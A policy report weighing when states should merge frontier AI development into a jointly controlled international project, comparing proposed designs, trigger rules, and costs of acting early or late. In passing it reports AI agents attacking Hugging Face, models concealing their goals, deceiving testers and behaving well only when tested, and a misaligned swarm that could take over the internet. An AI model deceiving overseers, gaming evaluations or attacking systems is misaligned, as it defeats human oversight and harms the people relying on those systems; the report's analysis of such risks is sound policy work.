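# When to pool frontier AI development under joint international control: choosing the trigger

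## Pooling frontier AI development and the parts of a trigger

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. A handful of competing companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed ending that competition by merging the work into a single project run jointly by several states, much as European states run CERN, their particle physics laboratory near Geneva. As of December 2026, no treaty for such a project exists.

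Governments have reasons to refuse joint control of frontier AI development now. Their own developers bring them money and military advantage, and they may doubt that the danger is as great as the proposals assume. They might accept joint control later if they came to believe that AI was close to a stage that no country could safely reach alone. They could agree in advance on how to recognize that point by setting a trigger, which is a rule that states what must be found, who must find it, and what action follows.

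### What counts as pooling

Pooling means moving frontier AI development out of competing companies or states and into one project under joint international control, called the joint project in this report. A merger of only American laboratories would not be pooling, because it would put the work in one place without sharing control internationally. A treaty among many states that bound every laboratory to common safety rules would not be pooling either, because the laboratories would still compete.

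A pause differs even more from pooling, because nobody builds the next generation of systems while it lasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a pause, where superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Pooling lets development continue inside the joint project, though a design can combine it with a pause for everyone else.

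National licensing and international inspection are easier to confuse with pooling because they also involve governments closely in AI development. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four separate institutions, and only one of them, a joint project, would change who builds the systems. Under domestic regulation, companies would notify their government before a large training run (the long computation that produces a model) and might eventually need its approval. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would monitor whether each country's regime worked. A chip agreement would deny the most advanced AI chips to countries without a certified regime.

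By that test, the agreements of 2026 fall short of pooling. In October the White House launched a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that the plan may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reported that the United States and 16 other countries had endorsed an initiative to speed up science with AI and widen researchers' access to advanced computing. These arrangements and the US–China dialogue of 2026 all leave the developers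 separate. The appeal reported in Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) is also for limits rather than a merger.

### Five designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the strictest and oldest of the five designs, a single highly secure facility with a world monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do most human work.) Every state could join, and the United States and China might lead. Members would outlaw any training run outside the facility above a set amount of computing, and cloud companies would block such runs. The suggested limit was 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that go into training a model. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model already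 in use had exceeded the limit by a factor of twenty. Hausenloy and his co-authors wanted the restriction to begin immediately. They imagined national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries growing into a treaty, and left political feasibility aside. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, would let innovation resume once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it was safe and beneficial.

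The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he calls it work in progress and is not confident in its specifics. He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not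 pass them alone.

In MacAskill's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty, which also appears in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, is milder. Members could still train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and they accepted oversight to check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Non-members that respected the limit would get a share of the profits, and those that did not would lose all AI-related trade. He is vaguer about timing. He expects advocacy inside the United States to open talks, while a few other democracies form a bloc in advance. He would like the project's very large training runs to start fairly soon, before their cost becomes politically impossible. But his main reason for drafting a treaty now is to have one ready in case "some event triggers a sudden and large change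 in political sentiment", and he does not specify the event.

Belfield's own joint project is a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and leading Western companies. He excludes China because he thinks the risk of espionage and theft would be too high. The United States would probably make the decisions, consulting allies but giving them no formal vote, so the project would be joint only in a loose sense. Allies could still withdraw, though, and some of them make equipment the project would need. Rival projects would remain legal, but they could not reach the frontier because chip makers would sell their most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership. The project would begin with a pilot in which members agree to buy the next generation of chips, build a computing cluster and train one frontier model. If that worked, they would pay for a larger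 cluster, with a new decision every one to two years, and only then absorb the remaining private and national projects. Each step depends on how well the project is doing rather than on evidence about the danger of AI.

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers many schemes. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked at OpenAI, describes one in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. It is a civilian effort that would pool the resources of many countries and companies and proceed in four overlapping steps. The members would first build secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety and agree a plan for scaling up, then scale AI well beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute weaker versions of the result around the world. The United States would lead from the start, close allies and chip-producing countries would join early, and he hopes that every country, including China, would eventually join.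 Competing at the frontier from outside might be illegal, depending on how far the coalition had got. He suggests starting with small reciprocal steps, such as one company committing 1 percent of its computing power, another matching it, and the first then going to 3 percent. He would combine this with promises that bind only once enough others have made them, which is already a kind of trigger, based on participation.

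*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written by 29 researchers and policy specialists and published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, addresses countries that have significant AI resources but not enough to reach the frontier alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The middle powers would combine computing, researchers and data to build frontier models without the United States or China, and outsiders would face no new bans. This adds a competitor to the race, so development is pooled only among the members. Abecassis and colleagues want to start now, arguing that entry costs are rising and that members will still have usable infrastructure if AI progress stalls.

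Two of the five designs would start at once, two would grow in stages, and Forethought's would start only after a political shock. None has a starting rule that depends on evidence about AI itself.

### The six elements

Such a rule has six elements, all of which are present in a smoke alarm that calls the fire brigade. The indicator is what is observed or measured, here smoke at the detector. The threshold is the level that counts, here a certain density of smoke. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be that the smoke has reached that density. A signal from one detector may be enough in a house, but a hospital might require signals from two because evacuation can itself injure people.

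The next part is the decision-maker. If the alarm calls the fire brigade directly, the trigger is automatic, because whoever installed the alarm made the decision in advance. If the alarm rings at a guard's desk and the guard chooses whether to call, the trigger is discretionary. The consequence is that a fire engine sets out. The last part is the exit, when an officer inspects the building, finds it safe, resets the panel and sends the crew home.

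A false alarm caused by burnt toast shows how the first three elements differ. The smoke is real, its density is over the threshold, and a second detector would confirm it, but there is no fire. A stricter standard of proof would not prevent this false alarm, because the fault lies in using smoke as a stand-in for danger. The opposite failure is a miss, such as a fire in a room without a detector, or one detected too late. Whether detection comes too late depends on the lead time, which is the interval between the signal and the point after which help no longer makes a difference. An alarm that gives four minutes' warning is of little use if the fire engine takes ten minutes to arrive.

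AI has had at least one clause of roughly this type. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It said a typical condition for doing so might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This was one company's promise and no state was party to it, but the promised action is a small-scale form of pooling.

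| Element | OpenAI's clause | What a pooling treaty would need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | How near another project is to AGI, and whether it is safety-conscious and shares the right values | Something states can observe in one another's projects |
| Threshold | "Typically", better-than-even odds of success within two years | A level that outsiders can check |
| Standard of proof | None | The kind and amount of evidence required |
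| Decision-maker | Nobody named, so in practice OpenAI | A body whose finding the members accept |
| Consequence | Stop competing and assist, on terms agreed case by case | A list of what moves into the project, and by when |
| Exit | None | Conditions for loosening or ending joint control |

The threshold is less exact than its odds and date suggest, because the odds are a forecast and can't be measured directly. Two competent teams with the same evidence could put a rival's chance of success at 35 and 65 percent, and the clause provides no way to choose between them. Differing definitions of AGI make the threshold even less exact. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. MacAskill's draft treaty sets the bar at essentially all economically useful tasks, done at a lower cost than the people who do them now. An AI system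 could meet the first definition well before the second.

The lack of an independent decision-maker is the more serious defect. OpenAI itself would have had to judge that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, and then give up its own project if it decided so. The charter also gave no outsider a say if OpenAI changed its mind. In April 2026 the company published *Our principles*, in which its chief executive expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts until they have sufficiently solved serious safety problems (Altman, 2026). He sets no condition for when such a period begins. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the new principles with the charter and found that they don't mention stepping aside.

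OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had a firmer consequence. Willison (2026), who traced its public wording over the years, describes a clause that would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The clause appeared to end in April 2026. The difficulty lay almost entirely in the indicator, because the meaning of "AGI" was contested and each side had commercial rights that depended on it. States would have much more at stake in the definition.

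The closest thing to a working model is in Forethought's draft treaty, but it applies only after the project has begun. If there is doubt about whether AGI exists, an expert committee decides. The members then have at most five years to replace the interim treaty with a permanent one, and they must do so by 2045 in any case. This provides an indicator, a decision-maker, a consequence and a backstop date. A rule for starting the project could use the same process only if the committee already existed, so states would have to agree on who judges the evidence before they agreed to pool anything.

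## What a signal must show before pooling is justified

A test could prove that a new AI system deceives its developers, and governments might still have no good reason to pool. They could make the developer withdraw the system, require better safeguards from everyone, or stop frontier training altogether. The case for pooling rests on four premises:

1. Danger: frontier AI will soon pose a serious danger.
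2. Competition: rivalry between developers is a main cause of that danger.
3. Comparison: a joint project would reduce the danger more than the available alternatives would.
4. Feasibility: states can still bring together the necessary chips, staff and model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

A test result or an accident provides evidence mainly about the danger, and sometimes about how much competition contributed to it. It provides little evidence about whether a joint project would work better than a pause. States have to judge that themselves, and they could do most of that in advance.

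### A danger that is serious and near

The evidence that the danger is serious is mostly forecasts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who together gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty percent of the researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. Some forecasts are now much shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. By November, according to the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all its authors thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless a deliberate slowdown prevented it.

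Sceptics object that these are forecasts about something nobody has seen. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is, by hypothesis, beyond our conception. Rendall and his co-authors reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They add that the possible loss is large enough to deserve attention even from people who think it unlikely. The size of that loss is a good reason to take precautions, but it was an equally good reason ten years ago, so deciding when to pool requires a signal that adds evidence that the danger is near.

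Direct evidence may come too late. Kokotajlo warns that a capable but misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might hide its misalignment until hiding it no longer mattered. The online essay *Towards mutually assured cooperation* similarly expects that people will recognise only in hindsight the moment when AI becomes militarily decisive. If so, states will have to act on indirect signs, because those that wait for proof will miss their chance.

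### How far competition is to blame

Developers can build AGI faster and more easily if they ignore safety. A developer that fears losing a race therefore has a motive to spend less on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and to keep its methods secret. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives some direct evidence of this pressure: after ChatGPT's success, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in developing language models. One careless developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone, however careful the rest were.

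That example concerns two American companies, and it is less clear that countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If the rivalry is mostly among American firms, American law could deal with it without an international merger.

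However, belief in a race can cause much of the same damage as a real one. Rendall and his co-authors fear that China will feel compelled to race if the American claim of a race takes hold. The Trump administration already argues against regulation by citing the risk of losing ground to competitors, so belief in a foreign race also obstructs regulation at home.

Competition can improve safety too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rivals have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation might also restrain the worst behaviour. Nobody has measured whether competition helps safety more than it harms it, so a signal for pooling should link the danger to competition. A dangerous test result alone would not do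 this, but internal records would if they showed that a company had cut its safety tests short because a competitor was about to release a model.

### Whether pooling beats its alternatives

In the Forethought note that contains his treaty draft, MacAskill compares an international project, led by democracies and including the United States, with three other arrangements.

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages of an international project |
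|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | It limits any one country's power, and so the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. It is more legitimate, likelier to share benefits formally, and perhaps further ahead of competitors, which would leave more room to pause. | It is more bureaucratic, so it could fall behind or make dangerous mistakes. More participants make secrets harder to keep. |
| Private companies under regulation | A monopoly is likelier, which could reduce racing and leave more time for safety. Government involvement could improve security. | Centralisation could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. |
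| A UN-led global project | It is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and is less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. | It is less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. |

Belfield tentatively concludes that the international project is the best feasible option. He hesitates mainly because it would be such an unusual regime, might make bad decisions, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He also considers three other options: large technology companies, a national project and an American-led allied project. He argues that shareholders and limited cash push companies to release products quickly, while a national project would hurry to gain an advantage over other countries and could be misused to undermine democracy at home.

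Both comparisons cover only ways of building AGI, not a pause or a system of inspected limits, so they can show at most that pooling is the best way to build it.

Some critics of MAGIC, the monopoly facility that Hausenloy and his co-authors proposed, think nobody should build it. They argue that the computing power of training runs should be capped because no one knows how to make AGI safe, and that this is as true of an international consortium as of OpenAI or the American military. Countries will want to exceed a cap for their own important projects if it is so low that doing so is certainly safe, but if the cap is high enough that exceeding it might be catastrophic, the consortium must not exceed it either. They also expect the public to accept a ban without exceptions more readily than one that exempts a supposedly more responsible group.

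The risk depends on how the builder behaves as well as on the size of the training run. A project without rivals could stop for a few months at a critical stage, which MacAskill thinks could be hugely valuable. A company with a competitor close behind would find that much harder. The value of the extra time depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably be too little, and he doubts that human researchers working without AI help would finish the work in a decade.

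The project would also have to use the time. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that an incautious government project could do more damage than leaving development with companies. She would give a board of technical experts binding authority over new training, and let technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a global project as only an indirect remedy, because it helps by letting members devote enough resources to preparation. The critics are right about a consortium that would build at full speed, but their argument is weaker against one that has fixed its stopping rules and has some evidence that the safety work can succeed in the time available.

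#### An inspection agency

Other critics prefer an inspection agency to a "CERN for AI". They think AI safety suffers mainly from weak enforcement and weak political will, and less from a shortage of research. If governments funded a CERN, these critics think it would probably be a new public laboratory that stayed two or three model generations behind the companies. They think the version that would help, a pause combined with a merger of all the leading companies, is unrealistic. They want governments to agree on international red lines first and then create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify compliance.

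Kokotajlo's group has a more detailed plan of this kind, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The United States and China would begin it by regulating their own companies and checking on each other, and developers would publish how they train their models. About 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo opposes any monopoly on AI, including a government's, and wants other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders. His group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5 to 20 percent.

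The historical record is discouraging. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, IAEA inspections apply largely to regional powers, and great powers have not accepted anything similarly invasive. They also find no clear case of major powers holding back a highly valuable military technology that had no ready substitute. They argue that an international monopoly might erode national sovereignty but would need less invasive monitoring. One likely reason is that inspectors enforcing a monopoly only have to find out whether a forbidden training run exists, whereas inspectors enforcing safety rules must examine what happens inside permitted runs. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear model on the grounds that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

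Limits on AI development, verified by inspection, are the strongest alternative to pooling. They could slow the race without creating a single dominant builder, and a joint project would need some inspection anyway to check that nobody was secretly competing with it. Pooling has the stronger case if states have seriously tried to agree on inspections and failed because they would not open their laboratories to one another.

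#### Shares in AI companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares foreign governments and citizens could buy, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. This arrangement would rely on corporate and property law that courts have long tested, and it could begin immediately. Rivals who owned part of the leading company would also have slightly less reason to race against or sabotage it.

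Bostrom points out that founding a "CERN for AGI" would not shut down any competing company or national programme. Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's design, did not prevent the Soviet Union and other socialist countries from building a rival satellite network, Intersputnik. A monopoly would require a binding agreement among all capable states to give up their own projects. Bostrom asks whether, if such an agreement ever became possible, states might also give up their projects in favour of a company in which they owned shares.

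Bostrom admits that other countries might defer more readily to a joint project than to an American corporation. The American government could stop the company from selling its best systems abroad, and he expects countries such as China to keep their own programmes partly for that reason. But his comparison shows a common error in arguments for pooling, which is to assume extraordinary political will for the joint project and only ordinary will for its alternatives. A crisis that made pooling possible would also make inspections and pauses easier.

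#### Concentrated power

A single project could become too powerful even if it is safe. For this reason, Forethought guessed in a 2024 note that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, but stressed that the answer is very uncertain. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Someone could more easily build secret loyalties into the AI. The project would be under no commercial pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have worse access to them. China might respond by centralising too. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an online essay, also argues that having several projects would ease much of the concern.

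Joint control answers part of this objection. MacAskill expects coalition members to insist on checks because each will fear the others. His design has switches that let the leaders of every founding state shut down the data centres, and it would unlock the encrypted model weights only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. These checks are a substantial advantage over a project run by one government, but they are less convincing as a substitute for competition between companies, because the members would first concentrate power and then depend on their own rules and hardware to contain it.

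### Whether states can still assemble a project

Of the three main inputs to AI, computing power is the most practical for states to control because the supply chain for chips has several chokepoints. The other two, algorithms and data, are easy to copy and steal. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, so no project could have a monopoly without American participation.

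Staff and money are harder to secure than this concentration suggests. Bostrom thinks espionage would be difficult to prevent in a project with employees from many countries, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. He also doubts that any version feasible now would be large enough to gain a commanding lead. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so waiting raises the price of entry. But he thinks talented people who would hesitate to work for a purely American government project might join an international one.

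Better algorithms pose a more basic problem. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people will be able to develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, at which point control over chips will no longer give control over AI. Kokotajlo replies that for the next several years, a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects that have most of the world's computing power. Both claims can be true, so pooling may be feasible for a limited period. That period may end earlier for weights than for chips, because no treaty can recover the copies of a dangerous model's weights once they have been published or stolen.

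### Which signals call for which remedies

Misaligned behaviour by an AI system supports pooling only if a promising solution takes time and developers are skipping it because they fear one another. When a system deceives its testers or breaks its developers' rules, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 by attacking the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the obvious first step is to withdraw and repair it. If every leading developer's models behave this way and nobody knows how to stop it, a pause makes more sense than pooling, since a joint project would inherit the unsolved problem. Sharing safety research may also help, and it is a much smaller step than pooling. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its rival to lose control of them.

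Misuse often happens far from the frontier. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, many predicted to be far more toxic than the nerve agent VX. A joint project for frontier AI would not have affected that company. Controls on access, such as letting people use a model online without giving them its weights, work better against this kind of misuse. If only the newest systems are dangerous, states could pool just the work relevant to that danger. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests a project that restricts harmful capabilities and speeds up helpful ones.

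The case for pooling is strongest in a close race. Convincing evidence of one would be that two or more developers are near the same dangerous capability and each is reducing its precautions because of the others. The main alternative remedy is a limit on the pace of development, verified by inspection. If the racers are states, war is also a risk. Rendall and his co-authors think a nuclear power might risk attacking a rival whose AI was evidently improving itself very fast. If both sides joined a joint project, it could reassure them because each would have people inside it. Merging only one side's laboratories could make the other side race harder.

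If one developer is far ahead, it has time to be careful, so competition may no longer be the main cause of danger. The threat is that whoever controls the leading project could dominate everyone else. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI might determine what happens next for the whole world, depending on how fast AI capabilities grow and how concentrated they are. Forethought concludes that this possibility strengthens the case for a coalition of democracies with explicitly temporary arrangements, and for credible promises to respect outsiders' sovereignty. The purpose of pooling here would be to share control, and the second premise would have to be that unshared control is a main cause of the danger. The leader has the least reason to agree to pooling once its lead is secure, so a useful signal would have to appear while it still needs other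 countries' chips, staff or goodwill.

### Two cases in which pooling is the wrong response

Imagine that an American and a Chinese company are each a few months from automating AI research. Leaked documents show that each has shortened its safety tests because of the other. Independent testers then find that both companies' best models conceal their goals, and no known method removes the behaviour. Nearly all the relevant chips are in declared data centres, and both governments have agreed to let inspectors in.

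The danger is near and competition is making it worse, but a pause looks better than pooling. Inspectors can verify that both companies have stopped, which removes the race. Pooling would add a shared team to build the next model when nobody knows how to make that model safe. This could change if researchers found a promising method that they could test only by training large models. A joint project might then be safer than letting two rivals run the experiments separately.

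In the second case, states wait too long. Suppose a dangerous capability first requires a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, and better algorithms cut that requirement by two-thirds every year. After four years, the requirement has fallen by a factor of 81, to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and thousands of organisations might be able to afford it by then. Suppose also that one developer has published the weights of a model with the capability.

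A joint project might have been the best remedy at the start. Four years later, it could own every giant data centre in the world and still not control the danger, because others could train a dangerous model below the treaty's limit or download one. Governments would do better to spend their money on defences, such as securing software and monitoring for engineered diseases, and to share whatever safety methods they had.

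## The costs of acting too early and too late

States can pool frontier AI development too early, either years before they need to or when there is no danger to avert, or too late for it to help. With any given indicator, making one error less likely makes the other more likely, because a lower threshold catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms. How low to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error would do.

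### What early action costs

The most obvious drawback of acting too early is that the benefits of AI arrive later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure much of what kills them. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means any x below about 97 percent. In a version where safety work lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

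Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also counts future generations should be willing to wait longer, a case Bostrom leaves for other work. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push to accelerate AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, pooling does less harm than a pause because the joint project keeps building. If it took six months longer than competing developers would have, the benefits would arrive six months later. At Bostrom's rate, about 31 million people die in six months, though superintelligence would not have saved all of them.

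Acting early also damages credibility. Bostrom expects people who have lived through a needless pause to conclude that it was pointless and to resist a later one that is needed. Warnings that governments ignore can also discredit whoever gave them if no catastrophe follows.

Researchers may also learn little from early safety work. Bostrom expects moderate progress while they have only precursors to study, then a burst of progress lasting weeks or months once they can study the real system, and then a gradual slowdown. A joint project that began when only precursors existed might lose its political support before the burst.

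Finally, an early treaty may be designed for the wrong technology. The computing limit proposed for MAGIC in 2023 was out of date from the start. A treaty written that year and based on the size of single training runs would not have covered swarms of cooperating agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Such mistakes can be hard to undo. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could harden into a permanent ban, and that the apparatus for enforcing it could push the world toward totalitarianism. Most designs for a joint project forbid or restrict frontier training elsewhere, so they carry some of the same risk.

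### What late action costs

By the time states act, thieves or developers may have spread the model weights, or the leading country may no longer need anyone else's chips or goodwill. The danger may also have already arrived. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models the effect of delay in that case. The model follows one laboratory from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project.

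A twelve-month pause at the start, with the laboratory's research computing moved to safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent. Later pauses help less, and a pause that begins after about month 17 raises the chance of catastrophe. By then the laboratory's existing model is dangerous enough that keeping it through a pause is risky, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

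Starting later can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier findings go out of date. Gan tried a case in which research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost. The best starting date moved to month 9, but even in this case, the most favourable to waiting, starting nine months too early raised the chance of catastrophe only from 27 percent to 30. In the main case, a laboratory that waited until month 17 lost the whole benefit. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and he models a pause in one laboratory rather than a merger of several. The finding that acting too late does more harm than acting too early is more likely to apply to pooling than the exact figures are.

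### How probable the danger has to be

Let p be the probability that a danger is present that pooling would reduce. Let C_early be the cost of pooling when there is no such danger, and C_late the cost of failing to pool when there is one. States that pool expect to lose (1 − p) × C_early, and states that hold off expect to lose p × C_late. Pooling is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

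p > C_early / (C_early + C_late)

The probability threshold for acting depends only on how bad acting too late is relative to acting too early. A government that thinks acting too late is nine times as bad should act above 10 percent, and one that thinks the two errors are equally bad should act above 50 percent.

In *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, Keith and Mason applied the same rule to warnings of weather too poor for a normal landing at Melbourne. For a Qantas flight from Singapore, a needless warning cost $1,390 and a missed one $10,535, so the crew should have planned for bad weather whenever its probability exceeded 11.7 percent. For a short flight from Sydney, the cut-off was 0.8 percent. But the forecasters gave everyone the same yes-or-no warning and issued it at about 2 percent, because they feared the consequences of a miss. This raised the average cost of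 errors on the Singapore flight from $128 to $231. Keith and Mason recommend publishing the probability and letting each airline apply its own cut-off.

An expert body on AI could also publish probabilities, so it would not have to decide how much each government should fear acting too late. But governments could not each act on their own threshold, as airlines do, because a joint project needs its main members to move together. They would have to bargain over a common threshold, and a reluctant country whose chips were essential to the project would have the most influence over where it was set.

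C_late is also smaller than the total damage from a catastrophe. Keith and Mason count as the cost of a miss only the losses that a correct forecast would have prevented. If pooling would lower the chance of a catastrophe by only a fifth, C_late is about a fifth of the damage, and it is smaller still if an inspected pause would reduce the risk nearly as much. Advocates who use the full damage from human extinction as C_late, and so get a cut-off close to zero, have skipped this adjustment.

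*Predictability and economic value* points out that the rule also assumes people can express the consequences as numbers and care only about the long-run average result. An airline can rely on the average because it flies the same route thousands of times, but states would probably pool only once, and a catastrophe might leave no second chance. That is a reason to act at a lower probability than the rule gives, unless a government thinks an irreversible concentration of power would be as bad as a catastrophe.

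### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that a danger serious enough to justify pooling is present in 2 percent of quarters. States have an alarm, perhaps a set of tests on the newest models, which sounds in 80 percent of the quarters with danger and in 5 percent of those without. Over 10,000 such quarters, the results would be:

| | Quarters with danger | Quarters without danger | Chance that the danger is real |
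|---|---|---|---|
| All quarters | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| One alarm sounds | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Two independent alarms both sound | 128 | about 25 | 84% |

The single alarm is wrong three times out of four, because quarters without danger are so common that false alarms in just 5 percent of them outnumber the correct alarms. A party that thinks acting too late is nine times as bad as acting too early should still pool when the alarm sounds, since the 25 percent chance that the alarm is right exceeds its cut-off of 10 percent. A party that thinks the two errors are equally bad has a cut-off of 50 percent, so it should not pool, even if it agrees with the first party about every fact.

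If states require two independent alarms, the probability that the danger is real rises to 84 percent and both parties act, but the pair catches only 64 percent of real dangers. The cautious party should still prefer this stricter rule by its own values, which count a needless merger as 1 unit of harm and a missed danger as 9. Acting on a single alarm produces 490 units from needless mergers and 360 from 40 missed dangers, for a total of 850. Requiring two alarms produces about 25 units from needless mergers and 648 from 72 missed dangers, for a total of 673. The single alarm is better only for a party that considers a missed danger more than about 15 times as bad as a needless merger.

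This depends on the two alarms erring independently. Two tests from the same laboratory may share a flaw, and a model that recognises when it is being tested might behave well in both. If the alarms always err together, the second leaves the probability at 25 percent.

The assumption that the danger is present in 2 percent of quarters matters just as much, and nobody can measure that figure. If it were only 0.5 percent, a single alarm would imply about a 7 percent chance that the danger is present, and neither party should act. If it were 10 percent, the same alarm would imply a 64 percent chance, and both should act. Parties who seem to disagree about a test result may actually disagree about how likely the danger was before the test.

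False alarms also change how people respond to later warnings. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith start with Aesop's villagers, for whom the burden of running to the flock is about a tenth of the loss a wolf would cause. The villagers should run whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10 percent, even if as many as nine in ten alarms are false. Real people lose patience sooner, so Roulston and Smith then assume that people obey warnings more readily when the threshold for issuing them is higher. In their simplest version, where the burden of protection is very small compared with the loss, this assumption raises the best threshold from nearly zero to 58 percent. Britain's severe weather service used 60 percent for its early warnings.

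Copying that figure for AI would be a mistake. When Roulston and Smith assumed a rare event and an audience intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5 percent of the expected cost, because near-certain forecasts almost never occurred. States would probably protect a trigger's credibility better by starting with steps they can easily reverse, so that a false alarm does little harm.

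### Whether there is still time

States should also set the trigger early enough that the lead time after the signal is likely to exceed the time pooling takes. That time includes checking the signal, reaching a decision, signing any agreements not already signed, and moving staff, chips and weights. Checking alone can take too long, as delays in declaring epidemics have shown. *Artificial Canaries* argues that early warning signs are valuable partly because they leave time for public debate, which would lengthen the process further.

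The estimates of T are short. Gan's whole scenario lasts 18 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, with possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. D could easily be longer. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established 43 months later, in July 1957. A crisis might speed up negotiations, but even if states cut D to 18 months, a trigger at the start of Gan's scenario would leave no time to spare.

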